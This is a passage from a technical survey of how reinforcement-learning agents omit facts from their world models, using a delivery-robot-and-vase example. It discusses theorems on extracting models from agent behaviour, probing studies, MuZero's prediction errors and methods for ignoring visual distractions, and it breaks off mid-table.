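Grimm and colleagues recommend value equivalence to engineers because models have limited capacity. Engineers usually train a model to predict the next state as accurately as possible. Grimm and colleagues show that when a model is too small to predict everything, this training can produce one that gives wrong values, even though a model of the same size could have given correct ones. They therefore propose training models on values directly, and they show that the training of MuZero, a game-playing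 program from DeepMind, roughly does this. This saves capacity because the training doesn't require the model to represent anything that the reward ignores.

Very limited agents may have to give up more than this. *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) allows them to do so through the limit D on squared error introduced above. When the flowers earn 0.1 points, a model that treats every vase as broken undervalues the detour by 0.1, a squared error of 0.01. An agent with D = 0.01 can therefore drop the vase from its model, even though the exact values depend on the vase.

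### How much one optimal policy reveals

An agent with a single reward can leave a lot out of its world model, but not everything. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much an observer learns about a world from seeing a policy that is optimal in it. The observer knows the reward and starts with all possible transition probabilities equally likely. In a world with n states and m actions, the observer learns exactly n·log₂ m bits, for any reward that is not the same in every state.

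The proof uses a symmetry. If a policy is optimal in one world and we swap the effects of two actions in one state, the policy with the same swap is optimal in the new world. Each of the mⁿ policies is therefore optimal in an equal share of worlds, so learning which one is optimal narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ. For the robot with four states and two actions, this is 4 bits, or four yes-or-no answers about a world with 24 free numbers.

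These 4 bits do not guarantee that the policy contains any information about vases. If all the transition probabilities are drawn at random, the vase's condition will almost certainly affect where the robot ends up, and therefore its reward. Worlds in which the vase makes no difference at all have probability zero under this assumption, and the proof sets them aside. The theorem therefore describes typical random worlds, and the vase example is not one of them. Real environments contain many things that do not affect a given task, so the assumption probably overstates how much of the environment a policy for one task has to reflect.

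### Reading a model out of an agent's choices

The *good regulator theorem*, published in 1970 by the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, shows that under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible follows a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby summarised it as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem proves much less. A deterministic policy may take the same action in every state. If following such a policy counted as containing a model, a robot that always takes the detour would contain a model.

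Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that can pursue many goals. Their agent is *goal-conditioned*, meaning that it chooses actions based on its observations and a goal it is given. A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and the agent achieves a composite goal by completing any one of several sequences. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. The *failure rate* δ limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, its probability of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least 90% of the highest achievable probability for that goal.

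The proof extracts a model by giving the agent either-or goals and watching its first action. Suppose someone replaces the vase after each drive, and the robot has some probability P of breaking it each time it passes. The goal offers two options:

- Press the green button, then drive through the corridor 20 times and break at most k vases.
- Press the red button, then drive through the corridor 20 times and break more than k vases.

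The robot cannot influence how many vases break, so it does best by pressing the button for the more likely outcome. If P = 0.8, the chance that at most 15 vases break is 37%, and the chance that at most 16 break is 59%. A perfect agent therefore presses red for every k up to 15 and green from 16 onwards. An observer who sees the switch at 16 out of 20 can estimate P at about 0.8 without looking inside the robot. The same procedure works for every combination of state, action and next state, so repeating it gives a complete model of how the world changes.

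Each attempt uses two steps of a sequence, one to get into position and one for the outcome, and the button uses one more. Twenty attempts thus need a goal of depth 41. An agent with a higher failure rate may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less accurate. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The upper bound on the error approaches zero as the goal depth n grows, for any δ below 1. A poor agent, with a high δ, can therefore need as accurate a model as a good one if its goals are deep enough. With P = 0.5, an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 50 has an error of at most 0.11. An agent with δ = 0.9 has the same bound at depth 442.

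### Why a rare hazard can stay unlearned

The limit falls as P gets smaller, but more slowly than P does. The table gives the limit for δ = 0.1, with its size relative to P in brackets.

| True probability P | Limit on the error at depth 50 | Limit on the error at depth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 (21%) | 0.024 (5%) |
| 0.1 | 0.064 (64%) | 0.014 (14%) |
| 0.01 | 0.021 (212%) | 0.0047 (47%) |
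| 0.001 | 0.0067 (673%) | 0.0015 (149%) |

At depth 50, the error limit for an event with probability 0.01 is about 0.02, so an agent can meet the standard while making choices consistent with the event never happening. In the either-or goals, depth 50 leaves room for only 24 attempts, and an event with a 1% chance has a 79% chance of not occurring in any of them. The best choice is therefore to bet that it will not happen at all, which is also the best choice if the event is impossible. Reducing the limit to half the event's probability takes a depth of 10 when that probability is 0.5 and a depth of 881 when it is 0.01.

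Here P is the chance of an outcome after a given action in a given state, so a rare state differs from a rare outcome. If the robot almost always slips on a wet floor, slipping is a likely outcome even if wet floors are rare. The theorem covers this case well because its goals can require the robot to wait for a wet floor and drive onto it repeatedly. Ordinary training doesn't include such goals. An agent that meets the theorem's conditions may still not learn that a dry floor has a 1% chance of being wet the next morning.

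The limit also doesn't depend on how much harm an outcome does. A small probability can matter if the reward attaches a large loss to the outcome. If the robot cannot see the floor, the detour is better whenever the chance of a wet floor is above 0.2/5, or 4%. To choose the best route, the robot only needs to know whether the chance is above or below 4%. Other stakes would create other thresholds, and an agent that faced many of them would have to learn the probability more precisely.

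An agent with only immediate goals needs no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance by a *myopic* agent, whose goals must all be met at the next step, puts no limits on the transition probabilities. The agent only has to know which action gives the best chance of success. Its choices would also be optimal in a world where every action had the same effect, and there the probability of any given outcome could be anything from 0 to 1. Its choices still reveal comparisons, for example that the corridor is at least as likely as the detour to lead to the desk.

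Richens and colleagues also tried the extraction on simulated agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions, but a simplified version of the procedure still worked. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. However, the researchers had built an explicit model into every agent, which it used to plan. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour alone, but not whether agents without a built-in model acquire one.

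### Agents that are good only on average

The theorem applies only to agents that do well on every goal it covers, act without randomness and see the complete state of the world. Few real agents meet any of these conditions, and work published in 2026 relaxes all three.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent does well on average over a set of tests and lets it choose its actions at random. Each test is a bet on whether something will happen. Nayebi measures *regret*, the fraction of the best achievable success rate that the agent loses. If the likelier outcome has probability ½ + m and the agent bets against it with probability w, the regret is

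w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

When the likelier outcome has a 90% chance, m is 0.4 and the regret is 0.89w. An agent with a regret of 0.1 on such bets must therefore get at least 89% of them right. When the likelier outcome has a 55% chance, the regret is only 0.18w, and the same agent could bet the wrong way more than half the time. An agent with low regret must therefore make the distinctions that clearly affect success, but it can ignore close calls. Nayebi uses this to derive a limit on the average error of the model that an observer can extract.

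An agent can have low average regret and still fail every test of one feature. If one test in 1,000 concerns the vase and the agent gets every such test wrong, this adds at most 0.001 to its average regret, and a developer who looked only at the average would not notice. The original theorem would have ruled this agent out. The weaker assumption extends the result to more agents but weakens the guarantee for features that are rarely tested.

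Nayebi also covers agents that see only part of the world and have to remember the rest. Suppose the robot looks down the corridor, then turns a corner and sees only a blank wall. Its current view is the same whether or not it saw a vase, so if it needs that fact later, it has to remember it. Nayebi proves that an agent does worse if it treats two such histories as the same when they call for opposite bets, because it will make the same bet after both and must often be wrong after at least one of them.

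For example, suppose the robot has a 95% chance of hearing something break if it saw a vase and a 5% chance if it did not. If 10% of the tests are about this sound, a robot that forgets the vase has an average regret of at least 0.047 over such pairs of histories. If none of the tests are about it, the lower bound is zero. Nayebi remarks that, in general, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

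A simple bet shows only whether an agent considers an event more or less likely than not, so an agent that treats a 1% hazard as impossible bets just as well as one that knows the true figure. To measure the probability itself, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varies that chance. If the agent chooses perfectly, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most 0.05 with 10 lotteries, which is too coarse for a 1% hazard, and at most 0.005 with 100. But an average regret of just 0.01 raises the limit to about 0.14, however many lotteries there are.

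### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that even an agent that randomizes its actions cannot do well without learning how the world works, as long as its failure rate δ is below ½. The proof needs this condition because an agent that tosses a coin between two options always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, so it would qualify with δ = ½ even though its choices give no information about the world.

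The guarantee is weaker than for deterministic agents. With 24 attempts and δ = 0.1, the error bound for an event of probability 0.5 is about 0.19, compared with 0.11 for deterministic agents. For an event of probability 0.01, the bound is about 0.09, nine times the probability itself.

Cifuentes also shows that an observer can extract a model from a deterministic agent with much simpler goals. The goals above combine a huge number of sequences because, for example, 16 out of 20 vases can break in many different orders. Cifuentes uses goals with just two sequences, such as "either the event happens once, or it fails to happen s times in a row". For an event with a 1% chance, the first option has a probability of 0.01 and the second 0.99ˢ. The second is the better choice until s reaches 459, so an observer using shorter runs cannot distinguish this event from an impossible one. Simpler goals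 extend the theorem to less general agents, but the observer still needs very long goals to detect a rare hazard.

Cifuentes proves that the limits for random agents still hold when the agent sees only partial observations, even if every state looks the same to it. The result holds because the goals in the proof refer to the true states of the world and have no deadline. After its first action, the agent can move at random until it has made all the required attempts. Only the first action reflects any knowledge, and to choose it well the agent must know the relevant probability. The agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has done so.

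Cifuentes notes that the conclusion fails if the goals refer to observations instead. An agent that always observes the same thing can then perform perfectly without knowing anything about the world. Adding a deadline or a penalty for delay might also break the proof. A robot whose camera cannot see vases still has to learn about them if whoever scores its performance can see them. If the score depends on the same camera, a robot with a perfect record may know nothing about vases. In practice, reward designers often have to rely on the agent's own sensors.

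### Will a general agent have blind spots?

Richens and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion for safety. Agents may come to understand some environments better than their overseers do, but the theorem implies that the overseers could extract an agent's knowledge from its behaviour, and that the extracted model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable. It does not follow that a sufficiently general agent will have to learn how everything works and so have no blind spots.

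That conclusion requires goals that involve every part of the environment. A robot might achieve every goal about its own position and its parcels, to any depth, as well as the best possible agent. Because the vase doesn't affect positions or parcels, the theorem applies to them as a self-contained environment and guarantees that the robot has a perfect model of them. The robot could still pursue millions of such goals without learning that vases break.

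*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that agents able to carry out a set of basic instructions, such as picking up a red block, must contain a *partial* world model, which may predict the results of only some actions or only some parts of the state. In experiments with a simulated robot arm on a table, planning with partial models earned more reward than planning with full ones because the planner had fewer possibilities to search. This gives designers another practical reason to leave things out. But when the planner had wrong information about which actions were possible, it failed badly even with a perfect simulator of the world, so a mistake about what to leave out can be serious.

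Training on more varied tasks should still help. If each task has a 1 in 1,000 chance of depending on the vase, and the tasks are independent, then a set of 5,000 tasks has a 99.3% chance of including at least one that does. But real tasks are not independent, because the same designers write many of the rewards and may overlook the same thing in all of them. An agent can also fail the few tasks that do depend on the vase and still have an excellent overall record, as the calculation with average regret showed.

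The theorem's assumptions also exclude many of the side effects that people worry about most. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state of the world to any other. A vase that stays broken violates this assumption because no sequence of actions makes it whole again, so the example with the buttons needed someone to replace the vase after each drive. The proof relies on repeated attempts, which are impossible when the damage is irreversible. An agent might well learn about irreversible damage another way, but this proof does not show that it must.

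Competence at many goals in one environment also doesn't guarantee competence in a changed one. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) recounts a 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that agents must have learned an approximate model of cause and effect if they keep performing well when someone intervenes in the workings of their environment. Richens and colleagues explain that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. If mops and wet floors always appear together, a robot can plan for any goal without knowing which of them causes the other. Once the cleaners start storing their mops in the corridor, the robot needs that knowledge to predict whether the corridor floor will be wet.

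Even where the theorem applies, it shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses that model for the task at hand. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weaker claim than saying the agent plans with the model. Failing to extract a feature from the agent's policy also doesn't prove that the agent hasn't learned it. An agent may have learned a good model but plan badly with it, in which case its choices would reveal only part of what it has learned, and a probe of its internal activations might find the rest.

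Suppose a robot is equally good at two goals, "deliver the parcel" and "deliver the parcel without breaking the vase". Its success at the second goal shows that it has information about the vase, but it may still break the vase when given only the first. Editing its internal signal for the vase could change its route under the second goal but not the first. Giving this robot the second goal would be enough to save the vase, whereas a robot that had only ever pursued delivery goals might first have to learn what a vase is.

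## What measurements inside trained agents show

The theorems establish only which facts an agent may leave out of its model. To find out which ones a trained network has left out, researchers record its internal activations in many situations and compare them with the facts of interest. They mainly use probes and *representational similarity analysis*, which measures how similarly the network encodes different situations.

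### What a probe can show

To probe the delivery robot for vases, a researcher would record its activations in thousands of corridors, label each recording "vase" or "no vase", and fit a linear classifier to most of them without changing the robot's weights. The classifier's accuracy on the remaining recordings measures how well a weighted sum of the activations predicts the label.

A probe can be highly accurate even if training taught the robot nothing about vases, because the camera image already contains the vase. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, point out that a network can only lose information from its input or make it easier to extract. Even a network with random weights passes on a great deal. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) provides an example from a network trained on reward to generate molecules. For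 every property tested, probes on an untrained copy of the network came within 0.036 of the score on the trained one. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 without training and 0.586 with it. To show what training contributed, a probe on the trained network has to score higher than one on an untrained network, not just higher than chance.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that most probes of language models also remain open to the objection that the probe itself learned the task. One check is to train the probe on shuffled labels. If it fits those as well as the real ones, its accuracy is not evidence that the model represents the feature.

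Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, separate three claims that people often run together when they say that a network represents something:

- *Weak decodability*: a probe predicts the feature on new data of the kind it was fitted to.
- *Strong decodability*: the same probe still gives the right answer when someone changes the part of the input that determines the feature.
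- *Steerability*: shifting the activations along the probe's direction makes the agent act as if the feature had changed.

If vases in the recordings stood only in sunny corridors, a probe for vases could score well by detecting sunlight. It would be weakly decoding the vase, and would still predict one after the vase was removed from a sunny corridor.

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran all three tests on π0.5, a robot controller built on a vision-language model. Their feature was task progress, the fraction of a task still to be done. A linear probe predicted it with an R² of 0.95. They then swapped the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, while the images still showed the robot handling the pear. The output hardly changed, so the probe was probably relying on the images alone. A second probe, fitted partly on swapped instructions, did respond to the swap, but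 its R² on ordinary data was only 0.33.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to steer the robot by editing the first layer to represent more progress through the task, but its actions did not become more like those of a later stage. Probes on later layers did not detect the added progress either, so the edit seems to have disappeared before it could affect the actions. The robot may still use information about progress that a different edit would change.

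A probe can depend mostly on signals that have little effect on behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that detects whether a language model is processing a true statement. They split the model's activations into thousands of components and ranked them by their weight in the probe and, separately, by their influence on the model's answer of "True" or "False". The top components in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing components that ranked highly in both flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing components that ranked highly only in the probe ranking flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

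| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The probe beats an untrained network | Training made the feature easier to read | Whether the feature affects actions |
| The probe only matches an untrained network | The input and architecture explain the score | Whether the agent uses the feature anyway |
| The probe does no better than guessing | That layer has no simple copy of the feature | Whether a more complex copy exists |
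| Steering changes the actions | The edited signal can affect behaviour | Whether the agent uses it to avoid harm |
| Steering changes nothing | That particular edit has no effect | Whether another copy of the signal does |

### Two ways to encode the same maze

Representational similarity analysis compares a network's activations directly, without training a classifier. The researcher records the activations for every state, subtracts their average, and computes the cosine similarity of each pair of states. This is 1 if the two sets of activations point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. If states that share some property are much more similar to each other than states in general are, the network has organised its representation around that property. Even highly similar states can have slightly different activations, and a probe might detect the difference.

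*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) uses this method to compare two standard learning algorithms, DQN and PPO. DQN learns the value of each action and picks the one with the highest value. PPO, a policy gradient method, adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and also trains a *critic*, an extra output that estimates the value of each state. Halvagal and colleagues trained one network with each algorithm to find the goal in a maze from overhead pictures. The maze, copied from an experiment on mice, requires six left-or-right choices, and only reaching the goal earns a reward. The two networks were identical up to their output layers, and both solved the maze.

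Halvagal and colleagues grouped the states by symmetry and, separately, by best action. Two states are *symmetric* if swapping them, and relabeling the actions to match, doesn't change how the maze works. For example, two mirror-image dead ends that are equally far from the goal can be symmetric even though the way out is left in one and right in the other. In the DQN network, symmetric states had similar representations and states with the same best action generally did not. In the PPO network, the reverse was true.

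This contrast is meaningful because the two groupings are quite different. Only 2.4% of all pairs of states are symmetric, while 30% share a best action. Of the symmetric pairs, 62% also share a best action, which explains why the DQN network also showed a faint grouping by action. Only 5% of the pairs that share a best action are symmetric, so symmetry can't account for the grouping in the PPO network.

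The algorithms also learn from different data, since PPO uses only experience from its current policy, whereas DQN also reuses old experience. To separate the effect of the data from that of the learning objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third algorithm, SARSA, which learns values like DQN but collects data like PPO. They trained it, and retrained the other two, in a smaller maze with extra rewards for getting closer to the goal. SARSA grouped states by symmetry, as DQN did, so the objective appears to cause the difference. In this maze, however, symmetric states also have equal value, so the value-based networks may have been grouping states by value instead.

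The pattern also appeared in other environments, but less clearly. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, both networks grouped states by action, but only DQN gave mirror-image states similar representations. In the video game Pong, the symmetry in the DQN network was weak, and the PPO network grouped states by action only in its last layers.

The maze contained no hazards, but the result suggests how an agent could fail to represent one. In the example where the robot can earn 0.1 points by using an unbroken vase for flowers in the afternoon, whether the vase is broken affects the value of the detour but not the best route. DQN has to output a different value for the detour in each case, so training pushes it to represent the two states differently. PPO only needs to take the corridor in both. Its critic doesn't need the distinction either, because a robot that always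 takes the corridor gets 10 points in both cases. A policy gradient learner can therefore easily merge states that differ only in a hazard, as long as the hazard doesn't change the best action.

It is less clear whether an agent would represent a hazard that lowers the reward on every route equally. The best action stays the same, but PPO's critic has to predict the lower reward. In the maze, the critic shared its encoder with the policy, yet it estimated values less accurately than DQN, and the representation still followed the actions. The critic may therefore do little to keep such a hazard in the representation.

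How a network groups states may affect what it can learn later. Halvagal and colleagues trained agents on one Atari game and then on another, using six pairings of three games. Earlier training raised DQN's final score in five of the six pairings, though in one case by only 0.01 points, and raised PPO's in one. DQN's score dropped by a large amount in the remaining pairing, when it moved from Space Invaders to Pong, whose symmetry runs in a different direction. The experiment used three random seeds and does not establish that the grouping caused the difference.

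They also gave a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, a written description of the maze. In every format they tried, the model's activations grouped places by best action. The activations showed clear symmetry only when the description laid out the maze as a tree, so the same network can encode or omit a distinction depending on how the task is presented.

### Do features without reward value fade?

Training on reward can make features that matter for reward easier to read from a network. McGrath and colleagues studied this in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. They probed every layer at many points during training, starting from random weights, for concepts such as threats and king safety. Many concepts became easier to read from the inner layers than from the board itself, often at about the same early stage of training. A second training run followed a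 very similar course. The probes used a fixed set of human games, so changes in their accuracy came from the network and not from changes in its play.

What an agent remembers can depend on reward in the same way. In an experiment from *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, agents reached a fork where the result of a move depended on which version of the environment they were in. Always guessing the most common next state was wrong 46% of the time. A decoder with access to the memory of an agent trained with a recurrent network was wrong 17% of the time. A decoder with access to the activations of an agent without memory did no better than always guessing the most common state.

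Neither study tested features that are irrelevant to reward. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) comes closer, because it probed PPO agents trained on reward alone for 50 million frames for a broad list of facts about 22 games, including object positions, scores and remaining lives. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

| Game | Guessing the most common value | Untrained network | PPO agent |
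|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Breakout | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Pong | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Tennis | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Mean of all 22 games | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The probe scored lower on the trained agent than on the untrained network in 20 games, the same in Asteroids and higher only in Tennis. On average, training on reward made the state of the game harder to read from the network. The most extreme case was Montezuma's Revenge, where the probe did no better than guessing. The agent never earned any points in that game, so training gave the network no signal to retain information about it.

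These scores don't measure blind spots directly, as the Pong result shows. The agent won by the maximum 21 points, which it could hardly have done without tracking the ball, yet the probe recovered almost nothing. The probe had to predict the exact value of each variable, from as many as 256 possible values. An agent that encodes only whether the ball is above or below its paddle would fail this test but could still play perfectly. The study also mixes relevant and irrelevant facts, tests agents only at the end of training, and describes its results as preliminary.

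In *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, Pendharkar (2026) trained an encoder on small artificial images to predict both its own next representation and the reward. One corner of each image contained a patch that was either on or off. When the patch determined the reward, a probe read it perfectly. When it did not, the probe was right about 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The encoder had 128 output numbers, so a network may omit a feature even when it has ample room for it. But the patch changed at random, so keeping it would not have helped the encoder predict its next representation either. The encoder might have been more likely to keep a steady object, such as a vase.

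In other experiments, irrelevant features partly survive training. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) trained image classifiers to recognise one feature, such as shape, while another, such as texture, varied independently of the correct answer. The irrelevant feature could be decoded less accurately from the trained networks than from an untrained one, but still well above chance. These networks learned from labels instead of reward, but the comparison is cleaner than in the Atari study because the irrelevant feature is known.

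*Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning with the Reward Sequence Distribution* (2023) describes encoders trained to predict the expected sequence of future rewards from images with moving backgrounds. The backgrounds were irrelevant to the task, but a classifier could still identify an image's environment from its representation. The encoders retained about as much of this information as encoders trained on two other prediction targets. Training the encoders to predict only rewards therefore did not remove background information from their representations.

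How much task-irrelevant information a network keeps depends partly on details unrelated to the reward, such as the size of its initial weights. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2022) reviews work on this effect. A network with large initial weights can solve its task with small adjustments, and its representation keeps much of the input's structure. A network with small initial weights has to build its features during training, and it compresses the irrelevant dimensions more. The networks in this research learned from labels rather than rewards.

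The choice of activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output) also affects how useful a reinforcement learning agent's representations are for new goals. In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) trained DQN agents to reach one goal in a maze, froze their representations, and tested whether these helped new agents reach other goals. With a standard activation function, the representations learned from reward alone made learning slower than starting from scratch. With an activation function that produces a larger representation in which few units are active at once, the representations consistently helped, even without any extra training objective. The reward was the same in both cases, but only the second network kept information about the maze in a form that later learning could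 use.

These results favour gradual fading over complete removal, with large differences between networks. They don't show how long a particular safety-relevant feature lasts. Testing that for the vase would require measuring how readable it is in the robot's untrained network, then repeating the measurement throughout training on deliveries. The AlphaZero study includes repeated measurements, but of concepts that help to win. The Atari study includes an untrained baseline, but only one measurement after training.

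### MuZero's model away from familiar actions

Probes measure what an agent encodes about the present. If an agent has an explicit world model, researchers can also test that model's predictions. MuZero has such a model, trained to be roughly value-equivalent to the real environment.

MuZero's first network encodes an observation as a *latent state*, a list of internal numbers. The second takes a latent state and an action and predicts the reward and the next latent state. The third outputs a value estimate and a *policy prior*, a probability for each action. To choose an action, MuZero searches through imagined sequences of actions, concentrating on those with higher prior probability. Training fits the predictions to real rewards, estimates of later value and the actions that the search tried most.

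*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 30 agents trained on CartPole for 100,000 steps, 30 on the spacecraft-landing task Lunar Lander for 1 million steps, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout for 500,000 steps. The experiment compared the total reward that each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward that the sequence actually earned.

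The model's predictions for the agent's own policy were almost exact a few steps ahead, but the errors grew with the number of steps. He and colleagues also tested every possible sequence of eight actions in CartPole and of four in the other games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward. This held in all three games and throughout training. Models from early in training were also inaccurate for the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least in CartPole and Lunar Lander. A model with these errors does little to help the search find better policies.

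MuZero plays well despite this because the policy prior keeps the search close to familiar actions. To make the search depend on the model alone, He et al. replaced the prior with equal probabilities for all actions and estimated the value of each imagined position by simulating random play in the model. The search then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout and worked only partly in CartPole. When they restored the prior, the search in CartPole followed action sequences for which the model's errors were smaller. Good performance in ordinary play is therefore weak evidence that the model is accurate elsewhere.

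The model made these errors when predicting reward, the quantity it was trained to predict. A robot with a similar model might plan its usual deliveries well but be badly wrong about the detour. If its owner then banned it from the corridor to protect the vase, the robot would have to plan with the least accurate part of its model.

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, looked at the latent states themselves. They trained MuZero on MountainCar, in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, and projected its four-dimensional latent states into three dimensions. The picture largely preserved the car's position and speed, although some regions were stretched or compressed and training had never asked for either quantity. This is a further case of a network recovering much of the world from reward alone. But position and speed both determine how soon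 the car reaches the top, so it is not evidence that irrelevant features survive.

De Vries and colleagues also compared the latent states MuZero produces by encoding each real observation in a sequence with those it predicts from the first observation and the same actions. The predicted states soon drifted into a different region from the encoded ones, and this happened repeatedly across experiments. MuZero's training has no term that keeps the two together. Different latent states can give the same prediction, so the drift doesn't prove that the predicted rewards were wrong, but it is a problem for probes. A probe fitted to encoded observations might detect a vase that the robot sees but miss it in the predicted states, where the robot would have to detect that its plan breaks the vase.

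An agent's habits can also shape its representation in a way that reinforces those habits. Networks often store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions for different features overlap, which does little harm if those features rarely occur together. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that has to fit three features into two dimensions and can choose between two actions. After the first action, features 1 and 2 never occur together, so an agent that always takes it does best to give them the same direction. After the second action, they often occur together, and an agent with this representation confuses them.

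With this representation, the first action earns 0 points and the second loses 0.5. If the agent switched to the second action and adapted its representation, it would earn 0.5 points without any extra capacity. It never switches, because the second action looks worse under the current representation, which won't adapt while the agent avoids that action. In experiments with PPO, agents that started with different preferences developed different overlaps and ranked the two actions in opposite orders. Giving the agents access to the states they had neglected reduced the confusion and raised their reward. An auditor who probed such an agent only in the states it normally visits would miss the problem, because the representation is the best possible one for those states.

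## Experiments that train agents to ignore distractions

Training on reward can make a network lose irrelevant features as a by-product. Some researchers remove these features on purpose, because agents that model everything they see often perform worse.

In *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem using Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a world model from camera images and trains its policy on experience imagined inside that model. Dreamer's model has to reconstruct each image, so training pushes it to encode the whole picture. They trained Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run, using world models of half, normal and double size. Model size made little difference when the background was plain. When it was complex, every model did much worse, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The cheetah was no harder to control, so the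 background was probably taking up capacity that the model needed for the cheetah.

Researchers usually test a remedy by adding irrelevant images to a control task. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) standardised this test. It added random colours, video backgrounds and camera movement to six simulated tasks, such as walking and catching a ball in a cup, without changing the physics or the rewards. One of the best algorithms averaged 820 points out of 1,000 without distractions, 343 with mild moving ones and 103 with moderate ones. At the moderate level, the algorithms barely beat agents whose camera faced backwards. The distractions also did more harm together than their separate effects would suggest. If those effects had simply multiplied, this algorithm would have kept 39% of its score at the moderate level, but it kept 13%.

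### Training pictures to count as the same

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned bisimulation, which merges states with the same future rewards, into a training loss. Their algorithm takes pairs of past observations and sets a target for how far apart their representations should be:

target distance = |r₁ − r₂| + γ × (distance between the predicted next representations).

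Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards that followed, and γ is the discount factor. The encoder's loss is the squared difference between the actual distance and the target. The algorithm alternates updates to the policy, the encoder and a small model that predicts the next representation.

Suppose the delivery robot earned 5 points for driving down the corridor on a wet floor and 10 points for doing so on a dry one. The target distance is then at least 5. If the two pictures differ only in the vase, the rewards are equal and the first term is zero. An untrained encoder may still put these pictures 2 units apart, both before and after the drive. With γ = 0.99, the target is then 1.98. After the next round it is about 1.96, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. Training therefore pushes the encoder to give both pictures the same representation.

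The loss uses only actions the agent took. A robot that always takes the detour earns 9.8 points whether the corridor is wet or dry, so the loss does not train it to distinguish those two states either. Exact bisimulation would distinguish them because it compares every action.

The bisimulation agent did substantially better than the others when videos played in the background, though an agent that reconstructed images generally did best with plain backgrounds. An encoder trained on walking also worked, unchanged, for new agents learning to stand or run. But Zhang and colleagues point out that it would not help a robot learn to pick up objects, because a reward for walking does not train the encoder to represent objects.

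### One model for the task and another for the rest

Fu and colleagues kept image reconstruction but divided the work between two world models, a task model and a distractor model. Their training objective has four main parts:

- The task model has to predict the reward.
- A small extra network learns to predict the reward from the distractor model's features, and training changes those features to make its predictions worse. This is the adversarial part, and it drives information about reward out of the distractor model.
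- Both models draw a picture, and a learned mask combines the two pictures into a reconstruction of the camera image.
- The distractor model also has to reconstruct the whole image alone. Without this, it could stay empty and leave everything to the task model.

The policy then trains only inside the task model. In one test, the agent had to move a blue block to a goal among similar blocks. Dreamer often mistook a yellow block for the blue one, while the new task model picked out the blue block and the goal. The method also scored higher than Dreamer and the bisimulation agent on three control tasks with video backgrounds.

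The distractor model can represent a vase that does not affect the reward. Because that model receives the robot's actions, it might learn that driving through the corridor breaks vases, but the policy would have no access to this information. Researchers who probed only the task model would miss it, so they would need to probe both models.

Fu and colleagues expect objects that collide with the target to end up in the task model, because a collision affects the task. Their block experiment cannot test this, because they had turned collisions off. Even if they are right, this would not protect a vase that breaks without slowing the robot down.

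### The vase among four kinds of information

In *Denoised MDPs*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) sort information by whether the agent can change it and whether it affects the reward. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal description of states, actions and rewards.) They give the example of a person who opens a curtain to let in sunlight and scares away a bird. The table adds the delivery robot, on the assumption that head office pays a bonus on some days regardless of what the robot does.

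| | Affects the reward | Does not affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
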